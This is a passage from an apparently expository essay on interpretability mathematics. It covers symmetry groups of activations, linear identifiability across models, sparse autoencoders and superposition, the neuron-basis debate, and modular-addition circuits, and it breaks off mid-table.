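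Other choices of σ give other groups. The sigmoid eˣ/(1 + eˣ) allows only reorderings. The function x³ also allows scaling by any nonzero factor, and scaling by −2 before the function is the same as scaling by −8 after it. A layer with no σ allows every invertible matrix.

### Do single neurons deserve special attention?

Interpretability researchers often study one neuron at a time, although a layer's activation space has infinitely many other directions. Godfrey and colleagues suggest that the intertwiner group may justify this habit for ReLU layers. The group maps the positive coordinate axes to one another. Any other finite set of half-lines that it maps to itself must also lie along the coordinate axes, because the group can rescale a vector with two nonzero entries into infinitely many different directions. The group therefore singles out the neurons' axes, which a random rotation of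 the activation space would not preserve.

Godfrey and colleagues tested the idea with *network dissection*, a method by Bau and colleagues that counts how many neurons in an image network match a concept from a fixed list. Bau and colleagues had found that replacing the neurons with random rotated combinations of them lowers the count. Godfrey and colleagues saw the same drop in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. After they removed the ReLU at the end of each of its blocks and retrained the network, rotation no longer lowered the count. In ConvNeXt, a design that also lacks an activation function at that point, rotation raised the count.

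This is decent evidence that ReLU makes its own axes easier to interpret. It's weakened because the networks without the final ReLU had far fewer matching neurons in any basis, so changing the basis could lose fewer of them. A transformer's residual stream also has no ReLU acting directly on it, so this argument gives no reason to read its coordinates one by one.

A second experiment tested whether retrained networks differ only by a reordering and rescaling of their channels (groups of neurons that share weights). The method, *stitching*, runs the early layers of one network, applies a fitted map, and feeds the result into the later layers of another. Godfrey and colleagues stitched 32 pairs of small image classifiers that were about 91% accurate. When the fitted map could be any linear map plus a shift, the stitched networks nearly matched the originals. When it could only reorder channels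 and scale them by positive factors, the stitched networks lost less than 10% in accuracy at all but one layer.

That is a surprisingly small loss for such a restricted map. But the remaining gap shows that some of what the two networks share lies in combinations of neurons, so one network's neurons are not just the other's in a different order.

### Keys, queries and a cosine that means nothing

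Attention layers allow much larger changes. In an attention head, each position in the text has a query q = W_Q x and a key k = W_K x, where x is the activation vector there. The dot product q·k, called the attention score, determines how much information one position takes from another. Queries and keys have no other role, so we can multiply all queries by an invertible matrix Λ and all keys by Λ⁻ᵀ without affecting the output:

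(Λq)·(Λ⁻ᵀk) = q·k.

This is the same rule that kept a probe's reading constant when the coordinates changed.

Let Λ = diag(2, 1/2), so that Λ⁻ᵀ = diag(1/2, 2). The keys (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. Multiplying them by Λ⁻ᵀ gives (1/2, 2) and (1/2, −2), which have dot product 1/4 − 4 = −3.75 and squared lengths of 4.25, so their cosine is −3.75/4.25, or about −0.88. Multiplying the query (3, 1) by Λ gives (6, 1/2). The query's scores with the two keys are 4 and 2 both before and after the change.

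Many language models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which limits this freedom. RoPE groups the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. Λ must commute with these rotations, so by Schur's lemma it cannot mix pairs with different speeds, and within a pair it can only rotate and rescale. This rules out the example above if the two coordinates form a pair. But we can still double one pair of query coordinates and halve another, if we make the opposite change to the keys. The cosine between the keys (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0) then changes from 0 to −0.88, as before.

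Yao and colleagues give a practical example, KeyDiff, which saves memory on long texts by using the cosines between stored keys to choose which ones to discard. Two sets of weights that compute the same function can make KeyDiff discard different tokens. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that KeyDiff works well in practice, but they do dispute that the cosines between keys explain why.

They also propose a replacement that does not have this problem. Let Ω be the average of qqᵀ over the queries that occur in some collection of texts, and define the distance between two keys by

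d(k₁, k₂)² = (k₁ − k₂)·Ω(k₁ − k₂).

This squared distance is the average squared change in the attention score when one key replaces the other. If Ω is the identity matrix in the first example, the squared distance between the two keys is 4. After the change, Ω is diag(4, 1/4) and the keys differ by (0, 4), so the squared distance is still 4. Ω defines an inner product for keys even in a middle layer, as long as the queries span the space. Like the inner product from the vocabulary, it depends on a choice of data, in this case the texts that supply the queries.

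### Equal predictions give a linear map

Two language models that make the same predictions can still have different final-layer activations. As the earlier discussion of word vectors showed, we can multiply all final activations by one invertible matrix and the word vectors by its inverse transpose without changing any prediction. Conversely, *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that, under a mild condition, if two models make the same predictions, an invertible linear map takes one model's final activations to the other's.

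Let the models have final activations λ(x) and λ′(x) for a text x, both of dimension d, and word vectors γ(y) and γ′(y). The log odds of word a against word b are λ(x)·(γ(a) − γ(b)) in the first model. If the predictions are equal, so are the log odds:

λ′(x)·(γ′(a) − γ′(b)) = λ(x)·(γ(a) − γ(b)).

Choose d pairs of words. Let L be the matrix whose columns are the differences γ(a) − γ(b), and L′ the corresponding matrix for the second model. The d equations together say that L′ᵀλ′(x) = Lᵀλ(x). If L and L′ are invertible, then

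λ′(x) = (LL′⁻¹)ᵀλ(x).

The matrix on the right doesn't depend on x, so a single linear map converts every final activation of one model into the corresponding activation of the other. The proof doesn't depend on how the models compute their activations, so one could be a transformer and the other a recurrent network.

The assumption that suitable pairs of words exist is called the *diversity condition*. It requires at least d + 1 words. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has about 50,000 tokens and final activations with on the order of a thousand entries, so it has more than enough tokens. An image classifier with ten classes and a final layer of 512 entries can't satisfy the condition.

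We only need to check the condition in one model if that model's final activations also span the space. The vectors Lᵀλ(x) then span all d dimensions as x varies. Since they equal L′ᵀλ′(x), L′ must be invertible too.

Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences by measuring how well linear combinations of one model's activations correlate with linear combinations of another's. As they had expected, the last layers were more alike than the earlier layers they examined. This supports the theorem only indirectly, because the four models have different widths and make different predictions. Roeder and colleagues also first reduced the activations to their directions of largest variance. Yao and colleagues point out that this step is sensitive to general linear changes of coordinates, although the correlation itself is not. In image experiments with a fixed final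 width, the similarity between separately trained networks rose with more data and with more hidden units.

### What the predictions leave open

Suppose the final activations have three coordinates, but the difference between any two word vectors is zero in the third. Then the third coordinate of an activation has no effect on the predictions. It could be any function of the text, so two models can make the same predictions without their activations being related by a linear map.

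Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, show that this is the only kind of exception. They drop the diversity condition and the assumption that the models have equal width. In each model they isolate the part of the activations that affects the predictions. For any two models with equal predictions, these parts have the same dimension and an invertible linear map relates them. The predictions alone determine this dimension, which is the rank of a table with a row for each text and a column for each word, where each entry is the log odds of that word against one fixed word.

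The theorem explains why some linear properties should be common to many models. Suppose that appending "Is the text written in English?" to a text always changes its final activation from λ to Aλ + a. In a model whose activations are μ = Mλ, for an invertible M, appending the same question changes μ to MAM⁻¹μ + Ma, which has the same form. So, if diversity holds, either all models with these predictions have the property or none do. Without diversity, this still holds for linear properties that involve only the part of the activations that affects the predictions.

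The same reasoning applies to analogies between words. Marconato and colleagues show that, within the relevant part of the space, the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" exactly when the log odds in the first pair are the same multiple of those in the second for every text. The parallel steps therefore reflect a regularity in the model's predictions, but the result doesn't explain why the predictions have it.

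Researchers also see parallel arrows in plots of the full activation space, where the theorem guarantees them only if the diversity condition holds. Marconato and colleagues infer that the irrelevant part must be small in those models. Either the diversity condition holds, or something about the architecture or training favours simple solutions.

Even with diversity, M can be any invertible matrix, so equal predictions determine whether two steps between words are parallel but not whether they are perpendicular. The right angles between concepts that Park and colleagues reported therefore also depend on the choice of an inner product.

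### Models that almost agree

Two separately trained models never make exactly the same predictions. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows that their activations need not be even approximately linearly related when their predictions are close in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure. KL divergence is the average of log(p/p′) over outcomes drawn from the first model's predictions, where p and p′ are the probabilities that the first and second models assign to an outcome.

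We can see the problem with four words, A, B, C and D. In the first model, their word vectors are at the corners of a square, in that order around the origin, each at distance ρ from it. Each text has one correct next word, and its activation is the unit vector pointing toward that word's vector. The second model is the same except that B and C have swapped places, along with their texts' activations. At ρ = 10, both models give the correct word a probability above 0.9999 for every text, and the KL divergence between their predictions is about 0.0005. The divergence goes to zero as ρ grows.

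But no linear map takes the first model's activations to the second's. The activations for A and C are opposite in the first model, so any linear map sends them to opposite vectors, but in the second model they are perpendicular. The models assign very different relative odds to the wrong words, but those words are so improbable that the difference barely affects the divergence.

Nielsen and colleagues also found that some pairs of image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, performed about equally well but had quite different final activations. This probably matters less for language, where several next words are usually plausible and the training loss depends on their relative odds.

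They address this with a stricter distance between models, based on how log probabilities differ across inputs and outputs. They prove that when this distance is small, the final activations must be close to linearly related. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks tended to be closer by this measure and to have more similar activations. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) continues this work with distances between logits, the scores from which a model computes its probabilities. Like the earlier work, it considers only the last layer, because existing theorems make that layer easier to analyze.

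In earlier layers, two models could compute the same function by different steps, so their activations need not correspond at all. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by studying how strongly each input token influences a model's output, a quantity that depends only on the function from inputs to outputs. It proves that if two models have similar logits, input tokens have similar influence on their outputs, under three assumptions: the prediction depends enough on the immediately preceding token, the influence changes smoothly as the input vector at any one position changes, and the influence fades with the distance between tokens.

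### Four things a claim should name

Yao and colleagues propose a rule for stating claims about activations. Such a claim should name four things:

- the group G of changes that count as mere redescription;
- the kind of object in question, such as a vector, a probe or a subspace, and how G acts on it;
- the procedure F that computes the object from the activations;
- the predicate P, which is the property that the claim ascribes to the object.

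For example, suppose someone claims that the plural direction and the sentiment direction are perpendicular in the residual stream after layer 15. G might consist of rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform rescalings. The object is a pair of lines through the origin, the procedure is to average differences between paired sentences, and the predicate is "perpendicular".

There are two checks. First, the claim must not depend on which description we use. If φ is the function from inputs to activations, then for every g in G and every object m we need

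F(g·φ) = g·F(φ) and P(g·m) = P(m).

The procedure must be equivariant and the predicate must be invariant. The example meets both conditions for rotations, because rotating all the activations also rotates the averaged differences, and perpendicular lines stay perpendicular.

Second, G must include every change to the activations that the architecture allows without changing the function the network computes. The same claim about two directions in key space fails this check, because diag(2, 1/2) is not a uniform rescaling. The query–key change does not rule out the claim about the residual stream, because it acts inside the attention head and leaves the stream unchanged. So we also need to state where in the network a claim applies.

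The first check on its own is too easy. If G contains only the change that does nothing, every claim passes. Yao and colleagues therefore measure the strength of a claim by the *largest* group under which it survives. Their audit of common quantities includes these:

| Largest group of changes considered | What survives |
|---|---|
| All invertible linear maps and shifts | the span and exact rank of centred activations; whether one subspace contains another; the dimension of their intersection |
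| Rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform rescaling | cosines between directions; angles between subspaces; directions of largest variance; which activations are nearest neighbours |
| Rotations, reflections and shifts | lengths and distances; the size of a steering intervention; a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error |

An analysis with several steps can end up in a lower row than it started in. For example, averaging differences to find a steering vector belongs in the first row. Comparing that vector with another by cosine moves the analysis to the second row, and reporting how long the added vector must be moves it to the third.

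These three groups don't cover every useful case. The claim "some neuron in this layer is active exactly when the picture shows a dog" can become false under an arbitrary linear map, or even a rotation. In a ReLU layer, though, it stays true when the neurons are reordered or rescaled by positive factors. It can therefore pass both checks if we take G to be the intertwiner group, whereas a claim about cosines in the same layer can't. A sparse autoencoder also involves a choice of coordinates for its list of directions, and recovering the individual directions is a separate problem.

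The choice of which group of transformations counts as redescription can determine, before anyone collects data, whether two models have the same representation. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, by Huh and colleagues, concerns whether different models converge on the same representation of the world. If any invertible linear map counts as redescription, any two models agree as long as each model's activation vectors on the test inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as inputs. If only rotations, reflections and shifts count, models of different widths will almost never agree.

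### But we have one particular network

One objection is that training produces one specific set of weights. The keys (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular in the network we have, and it seems irrelevant that their cosine would be −0.88 in another network that nobody trained.

Yao and colleagues accept this only in part. Such a cosine describes these weights and the procedure that produced them. Attributing it to anything more general requires showing that it is stable across training runs with different random starting points, which they say researchers rarely do.

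A better version of the objection is that training does not select at random from the weights that compute a given function. Many training procedures use *weight decay*, which in its simplest form adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Suppose W_Q and W_K are both the 2 × 2 identity matrix. Their squared entries add up to 4, and after the change by diag(2, 1/2) they add up to 8.5, so the original weights have a smaller penalty.

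More generally, if W_Q and W_K have linearly independent rows, minimising the sum of squares over all choices of Λ determines ΛᵀΛ uniquely, so only a rotation or reflection remains free. This fixes the lengths of keys and the angles between them. Without RoPE, weight decay can therefore determine the inner product, which the function alone does not, at least if training reaches this minimum. Godfrey and colleagues likewise mention that weight decay reduces the freedom to rescale ReLU neurons, an effect their theory does not take into account.

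So the geometry of one trained network is not necessarily an accident. But this also supports the reply, because the angles depend on the penalty as well as the function, and a different training procedure could produce different angles. Measuring how much they vary requires repeated training runs.

Small image classifiers that differ only in their random seeds can have quite different internal geometry. Godfrey and colleagues compared 32 pairs of such networks, using a score that equals 1 when the activations match perfectly. When they allowed the best rotation or reflection of the channels, the average score was 0.77 at the third layer and 0.51 at the tenth. When they allowed only reordering and rescaling, it was 0.62 and 0.44. Most of the disagreement at the tenth layer therefore remained after rotation. A claim about angles in one of these networks would need checking in the others before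 anyone could treat it as typical of the architecture.

Some questions can be answered by studying a single network. A company that wants to know whether adding a certain vector stops its model from refusing harmless requests can test this on that model. The result does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because a change of coordinates transforms the steering vector along with the activations.

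## Can sparsity single out individual features?

A trained network's activation space contains infinitely many directions, and many researchers hope to use sparsity to identify the ones that represent features. Any one input should involve only a few of the properties that a model can represent. A French recipe, for example, involves neither Welsh nor tax law. The activations would then form a pattern that reveals the feature directions.

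### What sparsity rules out

We can write an activation as y = Φx, where the columns of the matrix Φ are m feature directions in an n-dimensional space and the entries of x are the strengths of the features in this input. Researchers call Φ the dictionary and x the code. A code is s-sparse if at most s of its entries are nonzero.

Without sparsity, the activations tell us very little about the dictionary. For any invertible m × m matrix R,

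Φx = (ΦR⁻¹)(Rx),

so the dictionary ΦR⁻¹ with the codes Rx fits every activation just as well. But R usually spoils the sparsity. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and never occur together, so that every activation lies on one of the axes. If we rotate the dictionary by 45 degrees, the activation (1, 0) needs two nonzero strengths where it used to need one.

Suppose R keeps every s-sparse code s-sparse, for some s smaller than m. The codes that use only a given set of s features form a subspace spanned by s coordinate axes. The s-sparse codes are a finite union of such subspaces, and any linear subspace inside a finite union of subspaces lies within one of them. So R maps each of these subspaces onto one of these subspaces. Each coordinate axis is the intersection of the subspaces that contain it, so R also maps axes to axes. It can therefore only reorder the features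 and multiply their strengths by nonzero factors.

This is the group of changes that ReLU allows, plus sign flips. Fixing the length of every direction at 1 removes the scaling, and allowing only positive strengths removes the sign flips.

The argument compares only dictionaries related by a matrix R. If there are more features than dimensions, one activation can also have several codes in the same dictionary.

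### Five features in a plane

According to Elhage and colleagues, superposition is possible because only a few features are active at once, so the features' directions only need to be nearly perpendicular. A space of n dimensions can hold many such directions, since the number of unit vectors with pairwise dot products between −ε and ε can grow exponentially with ε²n.

Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress m numbers to n and then reconstruct them. It maps the input x to Wx and then to ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Training minimised the squared error, weighted by the importance of each feature, on inputs whose entries were independent and mostly zero. The columns of W formed opposite pairs, triangles or pentagons, depending on how sparse and important the features were. Levine compares this to the Thomson problem in physics, which is to find how mutually repelling electric charges settle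 on a sphere.

In the pentagon, five features share a plane, and neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. The dot product of two neighbours is 0.31, and that of two non-neighbours is −0.81. If we read each feature by taking the dot product of the activation with its direction, we get these values:

| Active features | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
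| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When one feature is active, a small negative bias followed by ReLU sets the readouts of the other four to zero. When two neighbours are active, each has a readout of 1.31 instead of 1, which is tolerable. But when features 1 and 3 are active, the largest readout belongs to feature 2, which is absent. A better decoder would not help, because directions 1 and 3 add up to 0.62 times direction 2. Feature 2 alone could produce the same activation, so the sparsest explanation is wrong in this case.

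### If we know the directions

Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, studies when a sparse code can be recovered from y and a known dictionary. A dictionary is *restricted-isometric* of order k with distortion δ if

(1 − δ)|x|² ≤ |Φx|² ≤ (1 + δ)|x|²

for every k-sparse x. In other words, Φ nearly preserves the lengths of sparse codes, although it must send some other codes to zero whenever m is greater than n.

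Suppose this holds for order 2s with δ < 1/√2. Then every s-sparse code x is the unique minimiser of ‖z‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of z, among all z with Φz = Φx. Candès proved this theorem, and Cai and Zhang found the best constant. A computer can find the minimiser efficiently, whereas searching directly for the code with the fewest nonzero entries is hard in general. The order is 2s because the difference of two s-sparse codes can have 2s nonzero entries. If two different s-sparse codes gave the same activation, Φ would send their difference to zero, which the first inequality rules out.

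The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the pentagon, the distortion of order 2 is 0.81, above 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, but minimising ‖z‖₁ recovers any single active feature. With two active features, recovery can fail, as the last row of the table shows.

Large random dictionaries do much better than the pentagon. If the entries of Φ are suitably scaled Gaussian random numbers, the condition holds with high probability once n is at least a constant times s log(m/s). For fixed s, the number of dimensions needed therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

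### Reading each feature with one probe

Minimising ‖z‖₁ takes a search, but the next layer of a network begins with a single matrix multiplication. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng therefore ask how many dimensions are needed if each feature has one fixed linear probe. The probes must return every strength to within ε, for all s-sparse codes with strengths between −1 and 1. Leaving out constants that depend on ε, they prove that

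- s² log m dimensions are enough;
- at least (s²/log s) log(m/s) are necessary, provided that ε isn't too small.

With a million features, of which ten are active, the compressed-sensing formula s log(m/s) gives about 115 dimensions. The two formulas for linear probes give about 1,400 and 500. The constants make these numbers unreliable as estimates of a layer's size, but the difference in growth rate matters. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the dimensions needed for compressed sensing and roughly quadruples those needed for linear probes. Superposition is still possible with linear probes, since the number of features m can grow exponentially with the dimension n when s is fixed.

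The proof that s² log m dimensions are enough uses the same unit vector as a feature's direction and as its probe. If the dot products between different features' vectors are all smaller than ε/s, then s active features can disturb a reading by less than ε in total. Random unit vectors in that many dimensions satisfy this bound.

The lower bound is harder because the probes may differ from the directions. The table of dot products between all the probes and all the directions has rank at most n, and its diagonal entries are close to 1. A theorem of Alon implies that such a table must have a sizeable entry off the diagonal. The same holds for the part of the table that belongs to any large enough set of features, so every such set contains two features that interfere by more than ε/s. Turán's theorem on graphs then implies that there are many interfering pairs. If n is too small, some probe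 responds by more than ε/s to each of at least 2s other features, and s of these responses have the same sign. When those s features are active together, their responses add up to an error greater than ε.

The proof also shows that a feature's direction must be nearly perpendicular to the *probes* of the other features, but not necessarily to their directions. Garg and colleagues construct examples in which the readings work even though the directions are strongly correlated with one another and so are the probes. This requirement avoids the trouble with cosines, because the dot product of a probe with a direction doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates.

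### If we have to find the directions too

Interpretability researchers have only activations and must infer both the dictionary Φ and the codes from them. This problem is called dictionary learning. According to Levine, classical theorems show that the activations determine the dictionary, up to relabelling and rescaling, when the codes are exactly sparse and their supports are well spread. (The support of a code is the set of features active in it.) Under these conditions, small amounts of noise cause only small errors.

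Whether sparsity can single out a feature depends on which features occur together. Suppose there are three features, and each pair sometimes occurs without the third. The activations then fill three planes, one for each pair, and the plane for features 1 and 2 meets the plane for features 1 and 3 along the direction of feature 1. But if features 1 and 2 always occur together, with strengths that vary independently, we never see a plane that contains one of their directions without the other. Any two linearly independent directions in their shared plane then fit equally well. The same ambiguity arises when a representation contains two copies of an irrep.

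Real features often occur together. For example, a text about the Eiffel Tower is usually also about Paris. Network activations therefore violate the conditions of the theorems.

### What sparse autoencoders do

The sparse autoencoder is a practical attempt to learn a dictionary anyway. It computes a code from an activation by x̂ = ReLU(Ey + b) and rebuilds the activation as Φ̂x̂, usually with a constant vector added. Training adjusts E, b and Φ̂ to minimise the average of

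|y − Φ̂x̂|² + λ‖x̂‖₁,

where λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. The resulting directions are often easier to interpret than single neurons. Each entry of the code comes from one linear probe, a bias and a ReLU, so the bounds for linear probes are probably more relevant here than those of compressed sensing. Garg and colleagues find that adding a bias and an activation function to the probes does not greatly increase the number of features a layer can hold.

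When features co-occur, the penalty can be lower for the wrong dictionary than for the true one. Suppose two features have perpendicular unit directions v₁ and v₂, and each has strength 1 whenever it is present. Feature 1 often occurs alone, but three quarters of the inputs with feature 2 also contain feature 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, we allow negative strengths and require exact reconstruction. With the true directions, the penalty for an input with feature 2 is 1 if feature 1 is absent and 2 if it is present, which averages 1.75.

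Now keep v₁ but tilt the second direction 30 degrees towards it, and call the result d. Then

v₂ = 1.155d − 0.577v₁ and v₁ + v₂ = 1.155d + 0.423v₁.

These inputs have penalties of 1.73 and 1.58, with an average of 1.62. Inputs with feature 1 alone have the same penalty as before, so the tilted dictionary has a lower average penalty than the true one.

More generally, let c be the share of inputs with feature 2 that also contain feature 1. For a tilt of θ, up to 45 degrees, the average cost of these inputs is

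c + (1 − (2c − 1) sin θ)/cos θ.

If c is greater than 1/2, a small tilt lowers the loss. The best tilt satisfies sin θ = 2c − 1 until it reaches 45 degrees, at c ≈ 0.85. For larger c, the best second direction is an even mixture of the two features. If the features are independent and sparse, c is the frequency of feature 1, which is far below 1/2, so this problem does not arise.

When c = 1, the result resembles *absorption*. If every text about the Eiffel Tower is also about Paris, the dictionary may contain a single direction for "Eiffel Tower and Paris". The separate entry for Paris then stays at zero on these texts, so it seems to detect Paris but unexpectedly misses texts about the Eiffel Tower. In *splitting*, a larger dictionary replaces a general direction with several narrower ones, such as Paris museums and Paris restaurants. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues,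 2026), a survey of interpretability, lists both among the failure modes of sparse autoencoders, along with duplicated features and features that change with the random seed.

If the conditions of the theorems held and training always found the best dictionary, two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations from different seeds would learn the same dictionary, up to the order of its entries. Disagreement between seeds therefore means that the conditions did not hold or that training did not find the best dictionary. Agreement would not prove that both requirements were met, because in the example with c = 3/4 every run might learn the same tilted direction. Any agreement score that matches directions by their cosines also depends on the coordinates of the activation space.

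Levine poses the question as an open problem, labelled MAIS-03. Let y = Φx + ξ, where the columns v₁, …, vₘ of Φ have length 1, ξ is noise, and the codes x are sparse but have correlated supports. We estimate the dictionary Φ by minimising the reconstruction error plus a penalty on ‖x‖₁, over all dictionaries with unit columns. Levine asks when every minimiser recovers the true directions up to reordering and scaling, and when it merges co-occurring directions into one. The answer should depend on the sparsity, the number of samples, the correlations between supports, and the *coherence* μ, the largest absolute dot product between two different columns.

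Even in the two-feature example, which has μ = 0, no noise and unlimited data, the true dictionary stops being optimal once c passes 1/2. With a general answer, researchers would know how much co-occurrence their method can tolerate, but they would still have to estimate the co-occurrence of features they haven't yet found.

### Features of the activations, or of the network?

A solution to MAIS-03 would still leave open Levine's question of whether the network uses the recovered directions. Suppose a layer has perpendicular unit directions for English, French, singular and plural, and each input activates one language and one number, each at strength 1. With these four directions, the penalty for every input is 2. With four combined directions, such as "French plural", every input needs only one entry, of strength √2, so the penalty falls to about 1.41 and favours the combined dictionary.

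Later layers may use language and number separately, or they may use "French plural" as a single unit. The activations these layers receive can be exactly the same in both cases, so no amount of data on those activations alone is enough to determine which the network does.

The activations can also contain patterns from the data that the network does not use. Suppose two input quantities always lie on a curve, but the network processes them as if they were unrelated. Its activations will still trace out a curve. A sparse autoencoder with enough entries will divide that curve into short segments, and the later layers may not use the boundaries between them.

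Combined directions can still be useful for monitoring what a layer contains. For example, somebody who wants to know whether the model represents plurals can add the entries for "English plural" and "French plural". Combined directions are less useful for explaining how the network computes its answer. Sparsity also doesn't always favour combinations. Ten languages and ten tenses need 20 separate directions or 100 combined ones, so a small dictionary may only have room for the separate ones. In that case, the researcher's choice of dictionary size determines whether the features are separated.

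A better reply is to intervene using *activation patching*, in which researchers overwrite part of an activation with its value on another input and see whether the behaviour changes. This can reveal that a direction has no effect. In the example with four combinations, though, it can't distinguish the two kinds of later layers, because swapping French for English only turns one of the four activations into another, and both kinds can respond identically to all four. To tell them apart, we would have to examine the later weights or try activations that ordinary inputs never produce. Transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders, help somewhat by learning a sparse substitute for a layer's computation instead of a code for its activations.

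### Are the neurons already the features?

Researchers turned from single neurons to learned dictionaries of features because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and superposition became the leading explanation for them.

Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, helped to establish this explanation but rejected it in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds that the neuron responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect.

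Cammarata blames the messy later layers of InceptionV1 on its architecture and on weak tools. When he first studied the last layer, almost none of its neurons were interpretable. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, he found 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret.

Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models, based on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. The audit treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation as separate *poles*. About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron branches out from its original meaning during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

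In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. The blog thezvi warns that this figure is not directly comparable with the 90%. A fairer comparison uses the same model, and Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons. But his tools have also changed since 2023, so the increase can't be attributed to more careful looking alone.

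Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, considers the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. According to Hindustan Times, he also worries that it is hard to guarantee a complete account of what a neuron does, and that a harmless-looking neuron could have a different role in combination with others.

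Cammarata concedes part of the first point. He says the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing, and that the reason several meanings share a neuron matters more. That is fair, but it makes the 90% figure a poor test of his theory, because someone who finds "iy" and "do it yourself" in one neuron can count them as two meanings or as one meaning with a history.

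Predictions are a better test. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's follow-up paper, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested predictions about neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through a few selected groups of neurons called experts. They had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy, though that comparison is fairly easy. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values simulated from the description, which undid 73% of the repairable damage. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

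Tigges and colleagues also removed the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations at each step, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) ran a similar test on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to be kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. So explaining a single prediction may involve more neurons as models grow, even if each neuron is easy to describe.

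In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods, but neurons were usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples at detecting harmful text.

Superposition would remain even if each neuron had a single clear meaning. A neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, so a layer's total contribution has the form Φx, where x lists the neurons' activations. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons but only 1,600 dimensions in its residual stream, so the vectors must overlap. We can, however, read this Φ directly from the weights, which removes the hardest part of dictionary learning if neurons are the right units. But a property such as grammatical number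 may depend on many neurons, in which case we could know what every neuron means and still not know which combination represents the plural.

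## How do trained networks add in modular arithmetic?

Nobody has a list of the features a language model uses, so we can't check a learned dictionary or a description of a neuron against the truth. Researchers therefore also study small networks trained on tasks with a known structure. The most popular task is modular addition, in which the network receives two whole numbers a and b from 0 to p − 1 and predicts the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 5, for example, 2 + 4 gives 1.

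The numbers form the cyclic group Cₚ, and we know all its irreps. There are only p² possible inputs, so we can test a claim about the network on every one. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no group structure built in, and it could fit its training examples by memorising them.

### Adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with p = 113 on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It has activation vectors with 128 entries, four attention heads and a layer of 512 ReLU neurons. They concluded that it adds numbers by adding angles. Write w for 2πk/p, where the whole number k is a frequency. The algorithm has four steps:

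1. The embedding, which is the table of vectors for the input symbols, turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb). It does this for a few frequencies k, and each k arranges the numbers around a circle in a different order.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine these values to get the angle of a + b:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
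3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).
   This step is linear, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that the weights can store.
4. The network adds up these scores over its frequencies and predicts the c with the highest total.

Let p = 5, k = 1, a = 2 and b = 4. One step around the circle is 72 degrees, so 2 is at 144 degrees, with cosine −0.81 and sine 0.59. The number 4 is at 288 degrees, with cosine 0.31 and sine −0.95. The first formula in step 2 gives (−0.81)(0.31) − (0.59)(−0.95) = 0.31, and the second gives (0.59)(0.31) + (−0.81)(−0.95) = 0.95. The point (0.31, 0.95) is at 72 degrees, which is the position of 1. Step 3 then gives these scores:

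| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
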